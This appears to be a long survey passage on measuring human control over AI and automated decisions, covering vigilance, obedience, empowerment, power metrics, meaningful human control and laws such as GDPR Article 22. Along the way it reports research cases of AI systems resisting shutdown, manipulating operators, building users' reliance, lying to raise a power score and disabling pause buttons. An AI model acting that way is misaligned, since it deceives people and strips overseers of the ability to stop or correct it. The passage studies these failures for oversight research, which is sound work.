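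Both caseworkers trivially meet the vigilance condition on this month's files, because it applies only when a stop is needed and the model made no errors. Vigilance still distinguishes the agreeing variant from the rubber-stamp variant, because if someone changed a correct approval into a wrongful refusal, only the attentive caseworker would stop it.

| Caseworker | Wrongful refusals she would stop | Correct refusals she would stop |
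|---|---|---|
| Slip | 5% | 5% |
| Rubber-stamp | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeing | 100% | 0% |
| Overturns every refusal | 100% | 100% |

Someone who overturns every refusal is perfectly vigilant by Carey and Everitt's definition, so an auditor also needs the last column. The caseworker in the slip variant, whose ResQu score was 0.32, stops right and wrong refusals equally often, which shows that she isn't using judgement when she overrides them.

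An auditor also has to decide what counts as the caseworker's information. If it includes the unread file on her desk, the rubber-stamping caseworker isn't vigilant. If it includes only what she has looked at, she knows only that a very reliable model recommends refusal. Signing is then the best choice she can make, and she counts as vigilant however many wrongful refusals she signs. The definition is useful for oversight only if her information includes what she could easily have found out.

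Testing vigilance means planting errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly used failures with no visible sign to test whether people working with AI coding agents would check the results unprompted.

### From conditions to degrees

Carey and Everitt's conditions are all-or-nothing. A caseworker who misses one wrongful refusal in a thousand fails the vigilance condition, just like one who rubber-stamps every decision. An obvious way to make the conditions a matter of degree is to measure how often each one holds.

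As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the caseworker asks for 60% of the stops that are needed (vigilance of 0.6), and the software carries out 98% of the stops that anyone might ask for (obedience of 0.98). If the two kinds of failure are independent, a needed stop happens

0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588,

or about 59% of the time. Perfecting the software would raise the figure only to 60%, while raising her vigilance to 0.8 would raise it to 78%.

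The independence assumption matters a great deal when needed stops are rare. Suppose 10 of the month's 1,000 files need a stop, so the caseworker asks for six. At 98% obedience, a stop would fail on 20 files, which could include all six. The share of needed stops that happen could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Testing the software on randomly chosen files will not show where in that range the share falls, so the office should test obedience on the kinds of case where people are likely to object.

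*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that a system may resist shutdown if it has information its overseer lacks, even if they share the same goals. Such a system would be least likely to obey when it and the overseer disagree about a case, which is some reason to expect failures of human control to cluster in those cases.

Measuring control in degrees also gives up the theorem's guarantee. However low the failure rate, the failures could be bad enough for some person that the system is worse for them than shutdown. Carey and Everitt use this argument to defend their strict conditions. A weaker guarantee is possible if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be.

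In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives a system five separate goals, ranked by weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. If the system learns these goals or plans imperfectly, the probability that it acts without approval, lies, or takes an irreversible step is at most a constant times the size of the error.

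For a single decision, his argument also implies a limit on the tolerable probability of failure. If *g* is the average benefit when nothing goes wrong and *B* is the largest possible loss, the expected result is positive or zero when the probability of failure is at most *g*/(*B* + *g*). With a benefit of 1 and a largest loss of 10, that limit is 1/11, or about 9%. Over many decisions, the guarantee of net benefit is much less useful, because it requires the lowest benefit to match the highest utility possible in one round.

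Nayebi treats obedience as a matter of degree but still assumes that the human is vigilant. There is no comparable bound for a caseworker who catches only 60% of errors, even though she accounts for nearly all the missed stops in the illustration.

### Who decides when a stop was needed

Carey and Everitt raise a serious objection to their own approach. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, so a designer would need to know that utility to build a system that guaranteed them. But a designer who knew it could build a system that maximised it, and instructions would be mostly unnecessary. People want to be able to correct a system because its designers may have misunderstood what people value.

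Nayebi makes a similar criticism and presents his five goals for the system as a way to avoid the problem. The goals don't require the human's true utility, but his guarantee of net benefit does, because it assumes both vigilance and caution.

The objection is a bigger problem for design than for measurement, because an auditor doesn't need to know in advance what everyone values. She only needs to find out whether a stop would have been better in a sample of past cases. Benefit law largely settles who was eligible, so a panel could reread 200 files and count the wrongful refusals the caseworker missed. Nobody could do the same for the chatbot, because only the user knows whether she wanted to keep talking, and the chatbot may have influenced what she would say about it.

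Obedience avoids this problem but requires a definition of "stopped". If the caseworker overturns a refusal after another program has begun recovering money from the applicant, the system has obeyed her only if the recovery stops too. Carey and Everitt include such programs in their definition of shutdown but note that researchers have given little attention to what shutdown means for complex systems.

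### When the system influences the person it answers to

Every measure that starts from the human's choice can overstate her influence if the system shaped that choice. In the interventional calculation, the caseworker's decision has an effect of 1.00 on the result even if the model's explanations determine every decision she makes. Obedience has the same problem, because it concerns only what happens after the request.

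Requiring vigilance rules out some manipulation, because a system that uses threats, deception or silence to prevent a needed stop fails to ensure vigilance. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other manipulation can still meet the requirement. For example, a system might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the two together were better than shutdown, a vigilant person would have no reason to stop the system, although the decision about computing power would hardly be hers.

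Some remedies try to make the system indifferent to whether it is asked to stop. *Utility indifference* gives the system compensating reward when someone asks it to stop, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the request. *Causal indifference* has the system plan for both being asked and not being asked, as if it could not affect which happens. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a more general form of causal indifference, in which the system's objective leaves out any gains that come through a delicate variable such as the overseer's state of mind.

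Indifference does not prevent a system from manipulating its operator. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which manipulating the operator earns the system a reward for an unrelated reason. Both kinds of indifferent system manipulate him, he sometimes fails to ask for a stop he needs, and his average utility is −1/4. Neither system gains anything by influencing his request, so no diagram of its incentives would have shown that influence.

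Vigilance can also wear away over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who is always free to ignore an AI adviser. Let ε be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the message builds her reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser earns approval for each message, and people who already rely on it approve more readily. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

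In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 now and raises it by up to 0.01 in every later round, with each round worth 5% less than the one before. Such a message can gain at most 0.097 over a session of 15 rounds, so the adviser never sends one, but in a session of 16 rounds the maximum rises to 0.102 and the adviser does send one. If the session has no limit and reliance does not fade, the same figures imply that the adviser would send 64 of these messages, raise reliance from zero to about 47%, and then go back to giving its most helpful answers. At the benefits office's rate of roughly 50 files a day, the 64 messages would take less than two days.

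A one-off test of vigilance at installation would miss this, because the system's messages later change how vigilant the person is. Oberman shows that enforcing a cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and that wiping the adviser's influence regularly and often enough removes the incentive to build it. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed. Someone outside the relationship must impose both measures, and the managers who would enforce them may be relying on the same adviser.

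## Power as the range of goals a person could reach

In the agreeing variant, the caseworker changes no outcomes all month, although she could have overturned any recommendation. Measures of exercised influence leave out that ability, but other measures count the influence available to a person, whether or not she uses it.

### Empowerment

The best-known of these is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* (2005) as something that animals and robots could usefully seek in any environment. They noticed that many advantages consist in having more options. Money provides options, and players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available.

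They treat an action *A* as a signal sent down a communication channel and the later state of the world *S* as the signal that arrives. The *mutual information*

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

is the number of bits that the later state reveals about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so Klyubin and colleagues use the largest value that any mix of actions could produce:

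empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*), over all possible mixes of actions.

Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel.

For one file at the benefits office, the caseworker can approve or refuse, and the result always follows her decision. H(*S* | *A*) is therefore 0, and H(*S*) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when she is equally likely to do either, so her empowerment is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit in the rubber-stamp variant, because the calculation uses the most informative mix of actions instead of her actual habits. An introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment* (2013), stresses that only the potential to affect the result counts. The rubber-stamping caseworker's ResQu score is 0, because that score depends on what her decisions actually add to the recommendations.

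Taking the maximum also prevents duplicate actions from hiding a real choice. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent takes each action equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the actions have only two distinct effects.

Noise and other people reduce empowerment. If the caseworker presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the channel from her *intention* to the result carries 0.714 bits, which is 1 bit minus the 0.286 bits of uncertainty that the errors add. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several who interact. The office where either of two signatures is enough to refuse shows the difficulty, because the first officer's empowerment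 depends on what we assume about her colleague. If he refuses 95% of the time, her empowerment is only 0.03 bits, and it would return to 1 bit if he stopped refusing.

A more basic problem is that empowerment ignores what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways for an AI to assist someone who has four possible goals and three steps to act. In the first, the AI blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. In the second, it freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she chooses. Her empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and 3.7 bits in the second, so an AI that maximised her empowerment would block her goals and give her the switches.

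### Counting the goals within reach

Alexander Turner and colleagues had already proposed a measure based on goals, called POWER, which is roughly the average success that a perfectly rational agent could achieve from a given position across many possible goals. Like empowerment, POWER does not account for a caseworker who signs everything out of habit, because it assumes perfect rationality.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make that allowance. They designed their measure as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase human power without guessing what anyone currently wants. They calculate one person's power in four steps:

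1. List the goals she might have. Each goal is an event, such as "this applicant gets her money".
2. For each goal *g*, estimate *V*(*g*), the probability that the event would happen if she were pursuing it. The estimate assumes that she acts partly from habit, sometimes chooses badly, and may be wrong about what other people will do. It also assumes that she expects the AI to take the worst action it has not committed itself to avoiding.
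3. Raise each probability to a power ζ greater than 1, and add up the results.
4. Take the logarithm to base 2, which gives a score in bits.

The formula is

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ.

Someone who can choose any of *k* goals and be certain of reaching it has a score of log₂ *k*.

The exponent makes reliable options count for more. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own. With ζ = 2, the first person's sum is 2 × 1² = 2, so she scores 1 bit. The second person can aim for any of four outcomes but has only a 1/2 chance of getting the one he chooses. His sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so he scores 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would score 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to prefer the first situation so that it has a reason to reduce uncertainty.

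Allowing for mistakes also limits how many options are worth having. If each option serves a different goal and ζ = 2, someone who picks correctly between two options 95% of the time has the most power with 18 options. Beyond that, the extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice. An AI that maximised empowerment would keep adding options past 18.

The treatment of habit matters most for the benefits office. Suppose the model recommends approval, and the caseworker signs from habit 90% of the time whatever she wants. If she wanted to approve the application, she would certainly succeed, but if she wanted to refuse it, she would succeed only 10% of the time. Her score is log₂(1² + 0.1²) = 0.014 bits, compared with 1 bit for a colleague who always acts on her own judgement. Heitzig and Potham's measure can distinguish the rubber-stamp variant from the agreeing one, but only if the 90% is known.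 The two variants leave identical logs, so an auditor would have to plant errors to find that figure, as when measuring vigilance.

Another weakness is that the score depends on how the goals are listed. If the office split "refused" into seven goals, one for each reason code, the colleague's score would rise from 1 bit to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, although the applicant's prospects would not change.

### Buttons without labels

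*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, warns against treating formal measures of empowerment as targets for an AI to maximise. If an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, she would gain little real power, but her measured empowerment would be enormous because each button does something different.

Heitzig and Potham work through a small version of this case. A person wants an AI to do either task A or task B. The AI can pick a task itself, offer two buttons whose effects it has committed to, or offer two buttons without saying what they do, so that she can only guess. The table assumes that she makes no mistakes when she knows what the buttons do, and that ζ = 2.

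| Arrangement | Chance of A if she wants A | Chance of B if she wants B | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does A | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Labelled buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unlabelled buttons | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | −1 bit |

Unlabelled buttons score worse than no choice at all because they add uncertainty that the person can't control. This answers the objection as long as the measure accurately represents what she knows.

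That condition is demanding because the AI would usually estimate what people know, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that errors in training could leave it with a convenient but false picture. They also treat a label as a binding commitment, so the example does not cover false labels. A caseworker's screen might have a button marked "send for review" that puts the file in a queue nobody reads. She would think she had a third option, and a model built from the software's manual would count it. An office could check whether such options work by asking caseworkers to produce particular results in a test system and recording how often they succeed.

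Even a measure of how strongly outcomes reflect people's goals can fail to distinguish a working control from a miswired one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define *goal revelation* as the information an observer of events would gain about what the person was trying to do. They compare an interface that delivers the intended one of two goals 90% of the time with one whose connections are swapped, so that it delivers the other goal instead. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, although the user of the swapped interface never gets what she wants. Detecting the difference requires a measure of whether people reach their goals.

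### Adding up the power of many people

An AI that affects many people needs a rule for trading one person's power against another's. Let *X* be the sum from step 3, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. Heitzig and Potham have the AI minimize the total of 1/*X* across everyone.

Suppose an applicant and a manager can each reach two goals, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI leaves the applicant only one goal she can reach, her term rises to 1. The total is then above 1 however many goals the manager gains, so his gain can't make up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham chose the rule to stop the AI from concentrating power among a few people, and relate it to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

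The rule does not always favour equality. Suppose a share *m* of some resource gives a person *m*² bits of power. An equal split gives two people 0.25 bits each, and the total of 1/*X* is 1.68. Giving everything to one of them lowers the total to 1.5, so the AI would choose that split.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from her goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where she wanted to go.

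They also list less welcome behaviour the objective could encourage. An AI doing research might discover things that only it can use, and so gain more power than the people it helps. It would also usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if the button were pressed.

It might also deceive people. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two people must each decide whether to cooperate:

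| What they do | Chance that each reaches her goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
| One cooperates, the other does not | 1/3 for the cooperator, 1 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | 1/6 each |

Each person does better by refusing if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect a refusal. If their expectations are correct, one of them gets the 1/3 chance. But if the AI convinces each that the other will refuse, both cooperate and get 3/4. With ζ = 2, the total of 1/*X* is 10 when their beliefs are correct and about 3.6 when both are deceived, so the AI has a strong reason to lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI expects them to do. They also say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. This defence works only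 if the measure captures everything important about power, but the measure has no term for knowing the truth about one's own situation.

### What the 2026 version changes

Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive most of the formulas in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* from explicit requirements. One requirement is that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase a person's power. Together with the other requirements, this implies that ζ must be greater than 1. However, they describe the formula for the chance of reaching a goal as a pragmatic choice.

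The new version takes a model of human behaviour as given, so it no longer builds in the assumption that people expect the worst from the AI. It also requires the list of goals to include at least one that the current state of the world already satisfies, so nobody's power can be negative. Unlabelled buttons still rank below having the AI pick a task.

The new version can also protect a person's last choice more strongly. Under the 2025 settings, enough extra power for two other people could make up for her losing it. In the new version, whoever sets the exponent ξ decides how many people it takes to outweigh her loss. If k other people have 1 bit each, no gain to them can compensate for one person's loss of her only bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one person when ξ = 1 and about a million when ξ = 20.

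Heitzig and Potham still expect that the AI might manipulate people's beliefs and prevent its own destruction. In one calculation, a person's power is 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves its pause button working only if she has less than about a 1 in 11 chance of pressing it at each step. An AI that maximises human power on this measure can therefore fail Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, specifically when people most often want to stop it. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so nobody has yet shown how an AI with the revised objective behaves with real people.

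### When helping one person disempowers another

An AI assistant usually serves one user, but its actions affect others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this effect on others in a simulated 5 × 5 grid containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square and get a new one whenever they reach it. The researchers trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective took the bystander into account.

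They estimated empowerment by trying each possible first move, letting everyone move at random for two more steps, and measuring how much information the first move gave about where the person ended up. This is mutual information with equally likely moves, not channel capacity. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often that happened in 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

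| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any drop counts as disempowerment, so these percentages do not show how much the bystanders lost. Rates near 50% are also weak evidence of systematic harm. The bottom row is much stronger evidence, because changing only the objective raised the rate from 27% to 96%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to stop it. The other assistant assumed that bystanders move at random, so it had already allowed for their movements.

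The assistant sometimes harmed the bystander through neglect. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no reason to go there. In another, an assistant that could not pull boxes ended up staying on the bystander's goal.

To fix this, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Weighting the two people equally was an arbitrary choice, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take. At the benefits office, applicants are the bystanders. A tool that helps caseworkers by filtering out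 phone calls could raise every caseworker's empowerment while removing an applicant's only way to correct a mistake.

### Whether unused power counts as influence

A measure that counts unused power gives the right result for the caseworker who agrees and for Baum and Laux's watchful supervisor, who would have stepped in if something had gone wrong.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the influence a person exercises, measured as the information her actions send into the world, can never exceed the influence available to her, which is her empowerment. Goal revelation, in turn, can never exceed the information her actions send. They do not treat unused empowerment as a failing. Someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits to pursue any of them, even if her surroundings offer more.

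But the rubber-stamping caseworker has the same unused bit as her careful colleague. The colleague doesn't use it because she agrees with the recommendations, while the rubber-stamping caseworker may not know when to object, or may not have time to find out. Reading all of a day's 50 files at 20 minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. She could overturn any one decision on good grounds, but she could not check them all, so adding up her bits file by file would exaggerate her power.

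People can also lose power they don't use. Oberman's model of an AI adviser shows how a person who remains free to ignore advice can come to rely on it. Her empowerment would stay at 1 bit throughout, but Heitzig and Potham's score would fall, as long as someone kept updating the estimate of how often she acts from habit. An office that reported only empowerment could cut the time for reading files to zero without changing the figure.

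## Meaningful human control and the legal tests of human involvement

A caseworker with no time to read files still has full authority over each one. Campaigners, philosophers and legislators have tried to rule out such empty authority by demanding that human control or involvement be *meaningful*.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 meaningful human control was a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. Governments broadly share the aim but have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

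Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave meaningful human control a philosophical definition that much later work builds on. They start from cases in which a human is involved without meaningful control, such as an operator who only presses a button whenever a light goes on, or one who contributes a great deal to an attack without knowing what the weapon can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so a court might convict neither operator, and perhaps nobody else. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the concept is meant to prevent such *responsibility gaps*, in which no moral agent is responsible.

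### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop the process responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make it someone else's. When a person acts through a machine, the machine becomes part of the process. This gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

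- *Tracking*: the whole system, including its human operators, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may hold her responsible for those effects.

Tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits model would fail in the same way if it got every refusal right this month only because the ineligible applicants happened to live in certain postcodes.

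Tracing extends the idea that drunk drivers, having chosen to drink, are responsible even for crashes they could no longer prevent. The same person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

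A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to her reasons and she is clearly culpable.

### Control and influence at the benefits office

In the rubber-stamp variant, suppose the model applies benefit law accurately and the office updates it whenever parliament changes the rules. A refused applicant would be approved if her income were low enough, and a more generous law would get many more applicants approved. The office's decisions therefore track the legislators' reasons. Tracing also holds if the manager understands the model's weaknesses and accepts that he must answer for its mistakes, even though the caseworker doesn't read the cases or change any decisions.

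Suppose another caseworker overturns half of the recommendations of each kind, judging applicants by how neatly they fill in the form. The results no longer depend on the recommendations, so her ResQu score is 1, the highest possible. But neatness is unrelated to eligibility, so tracking fails. Tracing also fails, because she has no way to learn which of her decisions were wrong, her manager believes she checks the evidence, and the model's supplier regards refusals as the office's concern.

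Whether the office is under meaningful human control depends heavily on whose reasons count. In the capped variant, refusals stay at 320 however many applicants are eligible, so the office tracks the reasons of whoever set the budget rather than the applicants'. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the choice of relevant people and reasons to moral argument about each case. Two auditors could therefore agree on how the office would behave in every circumstance and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

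Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between proximal reasons, such as wanting to brake now, and distal ones, such as planning to get home safely. A car can respond well to every reason to brake or merge without responding to the plan for the trip.

They apply this to AI agents that take many small actions, such as a software secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each action would defeat the agent's purpose, and reviewing only overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what its owner cares about. They propose that the owner set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then revise these after inspecting its logs.

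The benefits manager does a crude version of this when he sets the threshold. Counting the caseworker's overrides would not measure his control. His kind of control also has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who review only aggregate performance see harm to individuals late.

### Whether control requires causal responsibility

Douer and Meyer present the ResQu score as an estimate of how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility for the outcomes. A person who can never change a result has no control over it, but using the score as a test would require much more than the ability to change a result, because the score measures how much one operator's behaviour adds to the machine's.

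One objection is that someone else may be in control. Scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about whether a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is unnecessary, because a commander can be in control without being close to the attack in time or space, or being its immediate cause. But they doubt that today's commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough. The ResQu formula would count a commander's earlier choices as part of the machine's contribution, as it does with the manager's threshold.

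A person can also oversee a process without changing it. Baum and Laux give the example of a watchful supervisor and argue that such watching makes up much of effective oversight. The caseworker in the agreeing variant scores 0 even though she would have stopped any error. Douer and Meyer's premise is therefore plausible if causal responsibility includes other people's earlier choices and the ability to step in, but too strong if it means that the operator must score above 0.

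Tracking also has a weakness. The manipulative chatbot in Carey and Everitt's example overrules every request its user makes, yet it perfectly tracks whether she values the conversation. A defender of tracking could reply that the chatbot ignores another relevant reason, her interest in not being manipulated. That seems right, but it means an auditor needs a full list of the relevant reasons before passing a system.

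### From conditions to scores

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards:

1. The system has explicit limits, covering both what it can do and what it morally ought to do, and the machine stays within them.
2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the setting and one another's abilities.
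3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Every action of the machine has an identifiable link to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

The rule for the third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. Her authority exceeds her ability, and so does the authority of a caseworker who has 50 files a day and no time to read them. The rule can be used to identify this problem but not to measure its size. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that checking the first property, too, takes deliberation about the context rather than a yes-or-no test.

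Most attempts to produce numbers come from research on automated driving. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) describes four levels at which a car might track a driver's reasons: moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, put the reasons into a formula. The score of a planned path *T* is

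*B* × Σ (over people) *w* × Σ (over that person's reasons) *α* × *F*(*T*).

*F* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the path satisfies one reason, *α* is that reason's weight for the person, and *w* is the person's own weight. *B* is 1 when everyone has equal weight and falls to 0 if anyone has zero weight.

They tested it on a simulated car behind a slow cyclist, on a road whose markings forbid overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to obey the markings, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and dislikes being followed for long. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Other weights changed the ranking.

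The factor *B* depends only on the weights, so it reduces every path's score by the same proportion and can't change which path scores highest. The formula also rates how well one path suits a fixed set of reasons, so a car that overtook every cyclist, whatever the circumstances, would get the top score in this scene, although tracking requires its behaviour to change when the reasons do.

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tests for that change directly. The researchers showed a similar scene to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, and asked whether the car should overtake. Most experts on automated vehicles had recommended overtaking in an earlier survey, but the models never did without further guidance. The researchers then added 13 kinds of human reason to the instructions, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness. With these reasons, the largest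 model recommended overtaking in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the instructions also told it to reason step by step. The interventional effect of adding the reasons was therefore 0.67 without the step-by-step instruction and 1.00 with it.

The model responded unevenly to particular circumstances. With a car approaching, the estimated chance of overtaking rose from 12% to 74% as the time to a collision increased from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, which is sensible. But telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry lowered the chance from 12% to 6%.

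The requested length of the explanation had an even larger effect, although it is not a reason for or against overtaking. In one comparison, asking for only a few sentences cut overtaking from 93% to 0% when a car was approaching, and raised it from 77% to 97% on an empty road. This is the same kind of tracking failure as identifying wolves by the snow behind them, and a test that varied only the relevant reasons would have missed it.

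George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied 24 drivers in a simulator. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to correct it. Afterwards, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible, and that the car understood them.

As predicted, drivers felt less understood when they and the car pushed the steering wheel in opposite directions. But contrary to the prediction, slower reactions to the failure were associated with higher ratings of control. George and colleagues regard the study as a trial of the method because its participants were few and similar. Even so, the result is a reason not to measure control by asking people whether they have it, because an office that relied on a staff survey could get its best ratings from the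 people who are slowest to catch errors.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Laws on automated decisions need a threshold rather than a score because they must determine which decisions trigger extra duties. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, by the law firm TLT, lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

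Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 requires only a human in the loop, so a perfunctory sign-off could satisfy it. Under this literal reading, no variant would count as solely automated. The reading resembles the interventional effect of the caseworker's decision, which is 1.00 for the individual applicant in every variant.

European data protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2018 guidance, which requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) similarly holds that routine approval provides no oversight. Baum and Laux contrast Article 22 with the EU AI Act's Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. This requirement is closer to vigilance, and they think it may protect people better even when nobody has to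 approve each decision.

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a credit score produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

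The phrase and the finding correspond to different measures. The finding is a frequency, calculable from a log. At the benefits office, a recommendation to refuse leads to refusal 95% of the time in the slip variant and 100% of the time in the rubber-stamp and agreeing variants. If a court extended the reasoning to benefits, the model's recommendation could count as the decision in all three variants, even though one of the caseworkers checks every file.

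"Draws strongly" instead suggests causation, so the relevant measure is the interventional effect of the recommendation. That effect is large in the slip and rubber-stamp variants but zero in the agreeing variant, so on this reading the careful caseworker's decisions are her own.

### Newer tests in Britain, New York and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. That factor resembles the effect of the recommendation. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts.

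The rubber-stamping caseworker would probably fail the British test, and the agreeing one would pass. In the slip variant, the caseworker's 50 departures should not help her pass, because nothing she reads in the file affects them. Failing matters less than it used to, because the Act generally allows solely automated decisions if people can contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as the health records that an office handling disability claims would need.

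New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software for hiring and promotion. Employers must commission a bias audit and notify candidates if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement.

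New York's weighting rule most resembles a comparison of Shapley shares. In a simple weighted total, a criterion's Shapley share for one applicant depends on its weight and on how far the applicant's mark on it differs from the average. The rule uses only the weight. If the software gives every applicant the same mark, its Shapley share is zero for all of them, even if its weight is large.
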